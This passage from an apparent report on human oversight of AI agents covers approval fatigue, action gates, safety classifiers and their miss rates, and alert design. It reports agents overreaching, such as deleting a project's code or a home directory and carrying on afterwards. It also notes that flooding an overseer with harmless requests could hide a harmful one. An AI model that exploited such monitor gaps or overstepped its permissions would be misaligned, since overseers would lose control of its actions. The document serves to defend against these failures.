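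The model also starts from a perfect reviewer, which Turan admits is optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught 17 per cent early in a session. Multiplying the curve by 0.17 leaves the best share to escalate unchanged, because gains and losses shrink in proportion. With a capacity of 25, however, the reviewer would catch only about 10 per cent of the danger at the best share and 7 per cent at full escalation. Choosing the right number of requests would gain just three percentage points, but it is worth much more if a person can judge the requests that remain.

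Suppose the shop's engineer answered 43 requests during the evening and the agent held its routine requests after she went to bed. The 03:00 request to delete the folder of "old backups" is then her 44th. In the model, with a capacity of 25, she has a 38 per cent chance of approving it without noticing the danger. If better rules had sent her only three requests that evening, her reliability would be 1. Neither number is a forecast, because the model leaves out any recovery during her three hours of sleep and the sleep inertia afterwards. But the direction of the effect carries over to the shop, so the evening's routine requests make the dangerous one at night harder to catch. Anyone able to make an agent send many harmless requests could exploit the same weakness to hide a harmful one.

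### Alarm limits from process control

Chemical plants and refineries have long had a similar problem with alarms. Their engineers use limits from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and Publication 191 of EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines these limits in one table, and the most useful ones here are listed below.

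| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes, plant stable | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Split by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant respond before dealing with the next alarm. This target is based more on experience than on experiments. The magazine Chemical Engineering traces the targets largely to the practical experience of companies on the standards committees, and gives 12 alarms an hour as the most that an operator can manage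 over the long term. The IChemE Safety Centre adds that the limits suit large plants with central control rooms, and that other industries should adjust them. The Centre used the third edition of the EEMUA guide, but designers should now consult the fourth, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

The targets are achievable, but many plants have missed them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles. In normal operation, about a third had fewer than one alarm every ten minutes, and about another quarter had one or two. The rest had more. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human factors, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. The operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day. That is only two or three every ten minutes, barely into the "poor" range. During one incident, 8,500 arrived, at about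 12 a minute.

By this measure, the shop's request rate doesn't look bad. If the night runs from 19:00 to 07:00, its 60 requests arrive every 12 minutes on average. The 43 that the engineer answered before midnight came about every seven minutes, which exceeds the target rate but is still manageable, yet most of them were not worth her time. Alarm limits are set to give people enough time to respond, on the assumption that a response is necessary. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive asks that operators have time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. An approval request that is almost always approved has no such response, and people can habituate to it however slowly requests arrive.

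A designer therefore needs to measure not only the rate of requests but also the share that the overseer refuses or changes for a good reason. At the shop this share is at most one in 300. If the overseer hasn't refused a type of request for months, the designer should check that the overseer wasn't simply approving dangerous ones, and then look for a rule that can replace those requests.

The alarm limits are more useful for planning an incident. At one decision every ten minutes, the engineer can make four in the forty minutes before the disk is full, and she will be barely awake for the first. The priority split gives a rough idea of what should wake her. Five per cent of 60 requests is three a night, which is still a lot for someone who has to work the next day.

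### Block, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" that applies rules in a fixed order. Blocking rules come first, so no permission can override them. Rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and a person decides the rest. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage the actions could do. For a tired overseer, it helps to judge damage partly by how widely it would spread, and to treat doubt about an action as a separate test.

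*Reversibility* is how completely and how quickly the company can undo an action. It helps only if a person or an automatic check notices the mistake in time. A wrong server setting that takes five minutes to fix can still lose the company hours of orders if nobody sees that customers are getting errors. Automatic checks should therefore monitor the results of every action that runs without approval, and restore the previous state where they can.

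*Reach* is the number of systems and people that an action affects, including those outside the agent's task. The gate has to add up reach over the whole night, because many small actions can do as much damage as one large one. A deleted web server can be rebuilt in 40 minutes. If the agent deleted all 200, with a separate approval for each, rebuilding them one after another would take more than five days.

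*Doubt* covers whatever the system cannot establish about the action's target, effect or authorisation. In an example from Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found several jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

The sorting then goes as follows.

1. Establish what the action will do. The gate should judge a script by the commands in it, and a chain of commands as a single action. It should also look up facts that decide the matter, such as whether another copy of a file exists.
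2. Block the action if it would destroy something irreplaceable, send private data outside, weaken the agent's own controls or switch off the records of what it does. Tell the agent why, so that it can look for another way.
3. Allow the action if the company can undo it quickly, if its reach stays within a set limit and if there is no real doubt about it. Record it for later review.
4. For everything else, ask a person. Work out first whether the question can wait until morning, and whether several related actions can go into one request.

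When the gate can't determine an action's consequences, it handles the action one step more cautiously than usual. It requests the person's approval for a normally harmless restart if it can't determine which server the restart will affect. If it can't determine whether a folder holds the only copy of a backup, it blocks the deletion until it can.

| Action at the shop | Decision |
|---|---|
| Restart a service, move traffic or change settings on up to ten web servers | Allow |
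| Do the same on more than ten at once | Ask |
| Delete one web server | Hold until morning |
| Delete an old backup when newer copies exist elsewhere | Hold until morning |
| Delete a database | Ask, with a confirmation step |
| Delete the only copy of the latest backup | Block |

The limit is ten because the shop can handle its night traffic with ten web servers out of service during the agent's software update. Suppose that 46 of the present 60 requests fall under the first row, eight can wait until morning, three are blocked and three need an answer at night. The engineer then has three decisions to make at night instead of 60. Some of the 46 allowed actions will be mistakes. The rules don't catch those mistakes any better than she did, but they keep each one small enough to fix.

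Rules for allowing actions tend to loosen over time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that clicks on "always allow" keep adding to an agent's freedom, and that only two of 21 systems offered any way to reduce it. An expiry date on every such permission would help. A permission can also be too broad. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends permissions to run any Python program, because a Python program can do nearly anything.

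### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a person about an action is better than allowing it only if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the action is dangerous, *r* is the chance that the person catches it if it is, *L* is the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead, and *c* is the harm from the interruption, including the attention it takes from later requests.

In Turan's cost table, letting the worst kind of action run counts 50 times as much as a false alarm. With a perfect reviewer, it is then worth asking about any action that has more than a 2 per cent chance of being that bad. With a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the chance has to exceed about 15 per cent. Between those two figures, asking the weaker reviewer isn't worthwhile, but the actions are still dangerous, so the designer has to block them, make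 them reversible or improve the reviewer's chances of catching them.

Blocking has become the less disruptive choice because an agent can often carry on after a refusal. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode hands the decision back to a person, or stops if no one is at the screen. Designers also need to allow for these handoffs when they budget the person's attention, since a run of blocks may mean that the agent is in trouble and the person will get a hard question.

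Asking a person whenever the classifier is unsure can use up the budget very quickly. The classifier that Anthropic describes works in two stages. A fast first stage flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of real overreaching ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which lowers the share of harmless actions flagged to 0.4 per cent but raises the share of overreaching ones missed to 17 per cent. If the engineer reviewed the actions on which the two stages disagree, and the error rates at the shop were the same, she would get about 73 harmless requests on a night of 900 actions, more than she gets now. If the agent attempts one dangerous action every five nights, she would see about 3,500 harmless requests for each dangerous one that the second stage had wrongly cleared, and few people would still be reading the requests by then.

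The 03:00 request needs no such judgement. Before asking anyone for approval, the gate can check the folder against the shop's list of backups and find that it contains the only copy of last midnight's backup. The rule blocks the deletion and returns the reason to the agent. The engineer's phone still rings, because the disk is still filling, but she now has to decide how to make room without losing the backup, and a careless tap can no longer destroy it. To delete the folder, she would have to order it herself through a separate confirmation step.

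### Classifiers or better interfaces

Some people who study agents would let classifiers take over most per-action approval. Others think per-action approval has failed because of its design, and would rebuild the interface around the overseer.

The best argument for classifiers is that they outperform people in practice. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers. It did no worse late in a session, and would presumably do no worse at 03:00. Anthropic can also improve it from month to month. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built artificial attacks to find its weaknesses, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Inside Anthropic, it has stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units for running software). A person at the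 end of a long session might well have approved that action.

Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, treat expert attention as a scarce resource that designers have so far wasted. They would set limits within which the agent can act freely, have machines check whatever needs no judgement, and let people review finished units of work instead of individual commands. They also warn that if approval stays as it is and developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward agents for work that is easy to approve without checking.

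Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on knowledge that only the person has. A user who says "fix this bug" hasn't said which risks are acceptable, and a more capable model can't supply that information. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. As a precedent for better design, they cite browser security warnings, which most people used to ignore. Researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and people then ignored them much less.

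Some of these arguments are already out of date. Wang and colleagues analysed 21 agent products up to April 2026 and found that none relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intention, which they took as strong evidence for their argument. Four months later, Anthropic made such a model the default for many users. Anthropic has also partly addressed the concern that the checker could be misled. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker would most likely plant instructions. In an outside test, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, this is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off.

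The point about missing knowledge is stronger, and Anthropic's own analysis supports it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, it read "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. At the shop, it could make the same mistake if the engineer had earlier asked the agent to "free some disk space".

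Mitchell and colleagues draw their proposals for better interfaces from research on automation and human-computer interaction, but they did not test a rebuilt interface. We therefore don't know whether testers using one would have caught 20 or 80 per cent of the dangerous commands. Industrial safety gives some reason for hope. In *Control systems*, the British regulator HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly about one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Anthropic's testers failed 86 times in a hundred. But plant operators respond to an alarm they have trained for, while the testers had to notice something wrong in a prompt that looked like all the others. Until a comparable experiment tests a better prompt, it would be wrong to treat the 13.6 per cent, which comes from one particular interface,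 as the limit of human oversight.

The two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues want automatic filters to deal with the clear cases, and Mitchell and colleagues want automatic checks before human review. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is the work the shop's agent does. The evidence is strong enough to stop asking people about every routine command, but too weak to let a classifier make the final decision on an action that nobody can undo. The shop's agent makes about 73 requests a year that the engineer ought to refuse, and a classifier that missed 11 to 17 per cent of them would let through eight to twelve. The shop could tolerate that if they only changed settings it can restore in five minutes, but one of them might delete the only copy of last night's backup.

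## Showing the state of the work to someone just woken or worn out

When the engineer's phone rings at 03:00, the first screen has to show her what she missed while she slept. She will read it during sleep inertia, so the designer can't expect her to search for facts, do arithmetic or work out what a technical message implies.

### A poor alert and a better one

This invented message resembles what many monitoring tools send:

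> **CRITICAL: db-main-01**
> Disk utilisation 92% (threshold 90%), growth 0.2 points/min.
> Agent recommends reclaiming space by removing old backups: /srv/data/backups/db-main-01/arch…
> **Approve** / **Deny**

The message doesn't mention that the shop will stop taking orders, or when. It repeats the agent's mistaken description of the folder, and its only options are to lose the backup or do nothing. Under the rules in the previous section, the gate has already blocked the deletion, so there is no need to ask about it. Suppose the agent has also found that the nightly sales reports cause two-thirds of the disk's growth. A better first screen would be:

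> **The main database's disk is filling up.** It was 92% full at 03:00.
> **If nobody acts, the shop will stop taking orders at 03:40.**
> No data is lost. The system stopped the agent from deleting last midnight's backup, the only copy.
>
> **Pause the nightly reports.** The disk will last until about 04:50. You can undo this in 5 minutes.
> **Call the second engineer.** He needs 15 minutes to get to a laptop.
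> **Show other options**
>
> *Also open: 10 web servers are out of service for an update. The other 190 can carry tonight's traffic.*

*What is happening* comes first because the engineer doesn't know how the night's work has gone. The sentence uses her words and leaves out the server's name, which she can see with one tap.

The next line is *What will happen if nobody acts*, because people who have lost sleep cope badly with the unexpected. If she saw only "92 per cent", she would have to work out the consequence herself. If the consequence were trivial, she would also know from this line that she could go back to sleep.

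*How long there is* appears as a clock time. To get 03:40 from the poor alert, she would have to subtract 92 from 100, divide by 0.2 and add the result to the time of the reading. A clock time also stays correct when the connection drops, whereas a frozen countdown would still show 40 minutes at 03:10. She can see that she has a few minutes to wake up properly, but because pausing the reports makes the disk fill three times more slowly, each minute she waits to pause them brings the new deadline forward by two. If she pauses them at 03:05, the disk lasts until 04:50, but if she waits until 03:25, it lasts only until 04:10. While she decides, the screen should keep updating the deadline she would get by pausing now.

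*What she can still undo* matters because tired people are worse at knowing when they are wrong. The line about the backup also keeps her from thinking of the same deletion and ordering it herself.

*The choices* come last so that she reads the facts before she reaches a button. She also doesn't have to come up with a course of action herself, which sleep loss makes harder. The note about the web servers covers a side task that she would probably forget while concentrating on the disk.

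This order is an inference from separate findings about what tired people do badly. A team should test it against its existing alert, because results from sonar searches and business games may not apply to someone reading a phone at night.

### Open and restricted screens after a night without sleep

In *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, a University of Hull doctoral thesis supervised by Hockey, Sauer (1997) tested whether freer access to information protects people who have lost sleep. Sixteen people, most of them postgraduates in science or engineering, ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system after about six hours of training each. Their main task was to keep oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits while parts of the system failed. They also had to acknowledge alarms, log faults and record the levels in two gas tanks.

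Each person completed four two-hour sessions, using each of two interfaces once after normal sleep and once after a supervised night awake. The open interface let them see any reading and use any control at any time. The restricted interface let them use the controls and see important readings only while an alarm was on. The four groups did the sessions in different orders.

| | Open, rested | Open, sleepless | Restricted, rested | Restricted, sleepless |
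|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults correctly identified | 71.8% | 58.7% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Self-rated fatigue (0–100) | 36.4 | 61.6 | 31.1 | 59.9 |
| Self-rated effort (0–100) | 42.6 | 52.8 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

Neither sleep loss nor the interface significantly affected the main task. The three values were out of range for 13.2 per cent of the time after a night awake and 12.5 per cent after normal sleep. Participants acknowledged alarms in 7.0 seconds on average with the open interface and 14.5 seconds with the restricted one. Most of the delay came from sleep-deprived people using the restricted interface, who took about twice as long as people in any other condition. But some participants admitted leaving alarms on deliberately because an alarm gave them access to the whole system, so the gap partly reflects their annoyance with the interface.

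Open access helped rested people identify more faults, but the advantage disappeared after a night without sleep. Participants who had not slept looked at the cabin readings less often and intervened slightly more, 0.38 times a minute compared with 0.34. Sauer suggests that they were relying on alarms instead of checking for themselves. The important readings therefore have to be on the first screen, because a tired person may not look for them elsewhere.

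Open access also led some participants to take manual control when nothing was wrong, apparently to explore, and push values out of range. Because the restricted interface limited both readings and controls, we can't tell from the experiment which restriction mattered. A sensible compromise would be to keep every reading open but require a deliberate step to reach the controls, though Sauer didn't test this.

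### Patterns for status, numbers for detail

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, publishes NUREG-0700, a detailed set of guidelines for judging control-room interfaces. The current edition, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), made only minor updates to the chapter on displays. The recommendations and values below come from the previous edition, so designers should check them against the new one.

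The guidelines describe several ways to present a group of readings. A table suits comparing individual values in detail. An *integral* display combines the readings into one indicator of overall status and doesn't show them separately. A *configural* display shows each reading but arranges them in a pattern, such as a row of bars that line up when all is well. The NRC recommends integral displays for checking status at a glance, and configural ones when operators have to move quickly between the overall state and particular values. These are rules for reviewers, and the guidelines report no measured benefit for sleepy people.

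At the shop, a configural display could show the disk usage of each of the 12 database servers as a bar, with a mark at its usual level. One bar would rise well above its mark, so the engineer could find the problem without reading 12 percentages or remembering what is normal. The figure "92%" would appear beside the bar in case she needed it.

A single status light is quicker to read but can mislead. If the shop's light depended only on whether customers could place orders, it would stay green until 03:40. The NRC therefore wants operators to be able to see how software calculates such a summary. It also wants displays to distinguish what someone has commanded from what has happened. After the engineer presses "Pause the nightly reports", the screen should show "pause requested" until the database server confirms that the reports have stopped. On her connection, that takes at least six seconds.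 If the screen showed the reports as paused before then, she could believe she had solved the problem even if the command never arrived.

### Colour, text size and sound

Colour by itself is an unreliable signal. Some people can't tell red from green, and many phones shift their colours at night. People with normal vision may also disagree about what a colour means. The NRC notes that operators from fossil-fuel power stations usually associate red with an open valve, while those from the Navy associate it with a closed one. Its guidelines require another cue to carry the same information as each colour. In the shop's alert, the urgent item could always be at the top, with a triangle beside it and the word "filling" in the text, so red only reinforces the message.

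Emphasis works only when it is rare. The NRC suggests highlighting at most 10 per cent of what is on a normal screen. It says people can readily tell about 15 shapes apart, but allows no more than six in poor viewing conditions. If something has to flash, it should be a marker next to the text, because flashing text is harder to read. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021) give an example of overused emphasis in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, operators had 275 active alarms, 87 per cent of them marked as high priority.

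The right size for text depends on how far away the reader is. The guidelines measure it by the angle that a letter takes up in the reader's view, in minutes of arc, of which a full circle has 21,600. A letter that takes up *α* minutes at distance *D* has the height

*h* = 2π*Dα* / 21,600.

The minimum height for capital letters is 16 minutes of arc, measured as the angle a letter spans at the eye, and 20 to 22 are better for reading. On a phone held 35 centimetres away, capitals must therefore be at least 1.6 millimetres high, and preferably 2.0 to 2.2. If the phone is on a stand 70 centimetres away, they have to be twice as high.

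Large letters leave less room for long names. In a fixed-width typeface, the NRC wants letters at least 0.7 times as wide as they are high. At that width, the gaps between letters need to be at least a quarter of the letter height. If letters are 2.2 millimetres high, each letter and its gap take up about 2.1 millimetres, so a screen 65 millimetres wide fits about 31 characters on a line. The path in the poor alert is longer than that. "Last midnight's backup, the only copy" fits on two lines and tells the engineer what she needs to know.

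For contrast, the NRC uses a formula that combines differences in brightness and colour and requires a score of at least 100. For white, grey or black text on a background that is also white, grey or black, it reduces to

155 × (*Y*₁ − *Y*₂) / *Y*₁ ≥ 100,

where *Y*₁ is the luminance (the measured brightness) of the lighter of the two and *Y*₂ that of the darker. The lighter one must therefore be at least 2.8 times as bright. Light text at 200 candelas per square metre on a dark background at 20 scores 140. If sunlight reflected from the screen adds 300 to both, the score falls to 56 and the text fails. In a dark bedroom, the phone can dim both to a tenth and still score 140, which reduces the glare without affecting the contrast. The NRC advises caution with the formula when the difference in brightness is small, so testers should also check the dimmed screen by eye.

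Sound can reach someone who isn't looking at the phone or can't find her glasses. The NRC recommends short spoken messages that the listener can repeat, and a simple tone followed by text for anything complicated. After the ringtone, the phone might say, "Database disk filling, orders stop at three forty." Critical speech should be at least 20 decibels louder than any interfering noise. Where that noise reaches 80 decibels, speech would have to reach 100, so a light or a vibration against the body would be better.

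### Feeling a command instead of seeing it

Touch can convey more than an alert when the agent moves something continuously, such as a vehicle or a crane. In *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024), ten people watched a cursor follow one of three moving targets and pressed a key to show which one. A human operator, standing in for an automated system, steered the cursor with a joystick. In one condition, participants kept a hand on their own joystick as it copied the operator's movements. In another, they could see the joystick move but did not touch it, and in a third it stayed still.

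The experiment was based on the idea that a command shows what the operator intends before the result is visible. The joystick set the cursor's speed, so the operator moved the joystick as soon as they changed course, but the cursor took time to reach a new position. If *y* is the cursor's position, *u* the joystick command and *K* the strength of the operator's reaction to an error, then *y* + *u*/*K* is a better estimate of the target's position than *y* alone. In a computer simulation, adding *u*/*K* reduced the typical error from 0.66 to 0.46.

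Participants identified the right target 88.3 per cent of the time by touch, 84.7 per cent when they only saw the joystick move and 86.6 per cent when it stayed still. Only the difference between touch and sight was statistically significant, so the experiment didn't show that feeling the command was better than having no information about it. The comparison is also flawed because the operator steered less accurately in the touch and sight conditions than when the joystick stayed still, which affected how easily participants could identify the target. Participants had also practised the touch condition but not the sight condition.

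Several people said that seeing the joystick move distracted them, so alternatives are worth looking for when an overseer's eyes are already busy. The participants were rested, and a vibrating cab or thick gloves might mask the feel of the movement. Touch is also of little use for overseeing the shop's agent, because a joystick's movement can't convey which folder a command will delete.

### Keeping unfinished work and past decisions in view

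Doing something at the right moment is hard even for rested people. Participants in Sauer's experiment had to record the tank levels every four minutes, with a clock on the screen but no reminder. They did so within five seconds of the right time in only 29 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. Most of the other recordings were early or a little late, and participants missed 3 to 7 per cent. Sleep loss made no significant difference, but their timing got worse when a more difficult fault distracted them.

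The interface should therefore keep a list of unfinished work in the same place on every screen, with the time by which each item needs attention. The NRC warns that people may be less willing to look for information they have to navigate to, and less likely to notice it by chance. The engineer's list would include the ten web servers and, once she has paused the reports, a reminder to restart them.

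The operator also needs a record of her own decisions. An entry might read: "03:05: You paused the nightly reports so the disk would fill more slowly. Confirmed 03:05. Check again at 04:20, or earlier if the disk fills faster than expected." The entry shows that the command arrived, so she won't wonder whether to press again. It also records why she made the decision, so she can see when the reason no longer applies. Without this reminder, a sleep-deprived person may well stick to a plan that has stopped working.

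The same record can support a handover. If the engineer calls her colleague at 03:05, he can be at a laptop at 03:20. Unlike the plant operators Bainbridge described, he may have to act almost at once, with no time to get a feel for the situation. A structured handover uses the same headings every time, so that neither person has to remember what to mention:

1. The problem and its deadline.
2. What the first engineer and the agent have done, and which results the system has confirmed.
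3. What is unfinished, including side tasks.
4. What nobody has checked yet.
5. Who is responsible from now on.

The software can fill in most of this from its records, leaving the first engineer to correct it and add what only she knows. Without the fourth heading, her colleague might take silence to mean that all is well. He should repeat the deadline and the unfinished items in his own words, then press a button that makes him the overseer on both phones. A team can test whether the format helps by staging handovers with and without it, asking the incoming engineer questions with known answers, and counting the mistakes.

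### Taking over when the agent fails

People who have relied on a highly automated aid have trouble when they must work by hand, as the Berlin students did at night. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found this problem with the most automated of three aids in a similar simulator. But in an earlier experiment they discuss, participants coped better after a complete breakdown if their aid had carried out repairs automatically unless vetoed. These participants had spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses, which may have kept them familiar with the system. Differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret, but it suggests that what people do while the automation runs may matter as much as the degree of automation. The shop's engineer was asleep, so her interface has to provide the familiarity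 that checking would have given her.

Satellite control rooms handle failures in a useful order. Heinrich and colleagues describe spacecraft that automatically switch to a backup unit when something fails, because a person might respond too late to keep the service running. Operators first check that the switch worked. They look for the cause and return the satellite to normal operation only after it is safe.

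Suppose the shop's agent crashes during the software update. The first screen should show that 90 web servers have the new software, 100 have the old version and ten are out of service, and that the 190 working servers can carry the traffic. It should then give the next safe step, such as "Leave the ten servers out until morning", and a way to check that the site is still working. A list of the agent's last commands would be far less helpful, because the person reading it would have to work out the state of the servers.

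If she has to do more, the screen should lead her through short steps that each have a visible result. People who have lost a night's sleep can still follow clear rules. In Sauer's experiment, they also used simple on-off controls more, but did not make more use of settings that required them to predict an effect. Those on-off corrections worked in a simulator that responded at once. Over a link with a six-second delay, she could make a series of badly timed corrections, so the screen should show the predicted result of each step before she takes it. The names and controls should match those in the company's manual tools so that she doesn't have to learn a second set at 03:00.

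### Summaries written by the agent

The engineer can't read everything the agent has done. If it took 600 of the night's 900 actions before 03:00, reading them at five seconds each would take 50 minutes, ten more than she has. She needs a summary, and the agent is well placed to write one because it has information about what its actions were for.

The agent's summary will also contain the agent's mistakes. The agent called the folder "old backups" because it had misjudged the contents, and its summary would repeat the error in confident prose. The summary might also leave out the ten web servers because they have nothing to do with the disk. Tired readers are less able to resist a misleading summary, since sleep loss seems to make people more easily swayed by leading remarks.

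Putting the correct information next to the summary helps only if people use it. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong automated fault diagnosis, most of them without fully checking it. In their own experiments, they also found evidence that some people saw contradictory readings and discounted them, while others looked at the readings without taking them in. The aids in these experiments produced fixed diagnoses of known faults. An agent's summary is longer and more varied, so we can't infer from these results how often an overseer would miss an omission in one.

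Software should therefore compare the summary with independent records and show any conflict directly. A display might read, "The agent calls this folder old backups. The backup list shows that it holds the only copy of last midnight's backup." The NRC similarly recommends that displays show the difference between two numbers when operators need to know it. Software can't check every sentence this way, so the facts that affect a decision should not come from the agent.

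| What the engineer needs to know | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| How full the disk is and how fast it is filling | The server's own monitoring |
| Which web servers are in service | The system that distributes customer traffic |
| What the agent did and what the gate blocked | A log that the agent cannot change |
| Whether another copy of the backup exists | The company's list of backups |
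| How long it takes to undo an action | Restore times that the company has tested |
| What the agent was trying to do and what it proposes next | The agent, under a heading that identifies it as the author |

Independent records can fail too. The NRC has studied how faulty displays and instruments affect operators and used the results to write guidance on helping staff detect such faults. If the disk's monitoring stops, the engineer should see the last reading, the time it was taken, and the words "current level unknown". The agent must not fill the gap with an estimate that looks like a measurement.

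## Confirming destructive actions

Under the gate's rules, the shop's engineer answers about three requests a night, and sometimes one of them is for an action that nobody can fully undo. The usual protection is a confirmation step, which requires a further deliberate act before the action takes effect. Before adding one, a designer should try making the action reversible, delaying its effect, and narrowing its reach, in that order. These measures limit the damage even when a tired person gives the wrong answer.

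### Undo, delay and narrower reach

Public complaints about agents give some idea of how useful an undo function would be. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looked at 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. Where the report showed whether the damage could be repaired, 40 per cent of cases involved permanent loss, 29 per cent took considerable work to repair and 31 per cent were easy to repair. Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10 per cent noticed only later and 8 per cent never did. Of the agents whose reaction is known, 68 per cent carried on as if nothing had happened. People tend to report disasters, so these shares don't measure how often agents destroy files.

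The same paper introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent sees the results as if they were real, but the originals stay untouched until the user reviews and accepts the changes. The agent cannot accept them itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and return to an earlier snapshot.

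On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the same rate as without it, and needed fewer answers from the user. The developers ran these tests themselves, and 11 tasks is a small sample. A tired person can also approve the changes at the final review without checking them. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to sensitive files.

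Undo also takes up space, because a folder that the system has only marked as deleted stays on the disk. This doesn't solve the shop's problem at 03:00, which is a full disk. The reversible way to make room is to copy the backup folder to another server, compare the copy with the original, and only then delete the original.

Backups offer little protection if one command can delete them along with the data. In April 2026, a single call deleted a storage volume belonging to the company PocketOS, together with its backups. A company can prevent this by keeping at least one backup under a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access. The service that carries out the deletion should also enforce any delay or confirmation, because a prompt in the agent's window can't stop a call that bypasses the window.

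*Delay* means the system disconnects the data at once but erases it later. If anything still depends on the data, errors will appear while the data still exists. The delay has to be longer than people need to notice the error and respond. If the engineer's phone shows a picture six seconds old, the link then drops for thirty seconds, and her command takes another six to arrive, that adds up to 42 seconds, not counting the time she needs to think. An "undo" button that disappears after ten seconds would be useless to her. Some users discover a loss only much later, so a company should keep deleted data for days where it has the space.

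*Narrowing the reach* means allowing the agent to act only on the items it needs. In 50 of the 290 reports in the file study, the agent understood the task but did too much. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because the command line reads "~" as shorthand for that directory. The system should list the items a command will affect and block the command if the list changes before it runs.

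### The right plan on the wrong server

The remaining protection is to ask the person to confirm the action, and how much that helps depends on the kind of error. A *slip* is an action the person didn't intend, such as pressing the wrong button. A *mistake* is an action the person intended because of a wrong belief. Both kinds of error occurred during one night's work at GitLab, a company whose website stores and manages software projects.

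On 31 January 2017, GitLab's engineers were trying to repair db2, a standby database server that had stopped copying changes from the main server, db1. One engineer had said he was going to sign off, since it was around 23:00 his time, but GitLab's first account of the incident (GitLab, 2017) describes how he stayed on when this problem came up and became frustrated. The copying program hung without an error message. He thought a leftover directory on db2 might be blocking it and decided to delete the directory, but ran the command on db1. He noticed after a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left.

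Running the command on db1 was a slip, but the plan behind it was a mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the program was behaving normally and waiting silently for the main server. A colleague knew this but wasn't around. The deletion was unnecessary, but it would have done no harm on db2, the intended server, because the engineers had already wiped it that evening.

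The regular backups had been failing because the backup software was older than the database, and the mail system had rejected the error messages. The engineers recovered the data from a copy that one of them happened to have made about six hours earlier for other work. Moving it back took about 18 hours, and GitLab lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

GitLab began taking hourly snapshots and monitoring its backups, and it planned command lines that would show more clearly which server an engineer was using. It decided against making the delete command safer, because that would protect the data from only one of many causes of loss. These choices fit the order of preference above, in which quick recovery comes before better questions. Clearer labels also take little work, and they address the mistake that occurred, confusing one server with another.

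### The confirmation in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, the state of Hawaii sent everyone on the islands a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The officer who sent it had completed a confirmation step. Wiley (2018) gave the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a detailed account of the incident in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

At 08:05, just after a change of shift, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency began an unannounced drill. He phoned the officers on duty, pretending to be the military command, and played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill". The supervisor of the incoming shift had misunderstood who the drill was for and wasn't in the right place to oversee it. One officer opened a menu of live and test alert templates and chose the live one. The software displayed the prompt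 "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes".

The prompt used the same wording for tests and real alerts, and it didn't show the message again. The first sign of trouble in the room came at 08:08, when the officer's own phone received the alert. The agency stopped further transmission at 08:12, but it had no procedure for correcting a false alert and didn't send a correction until 08:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

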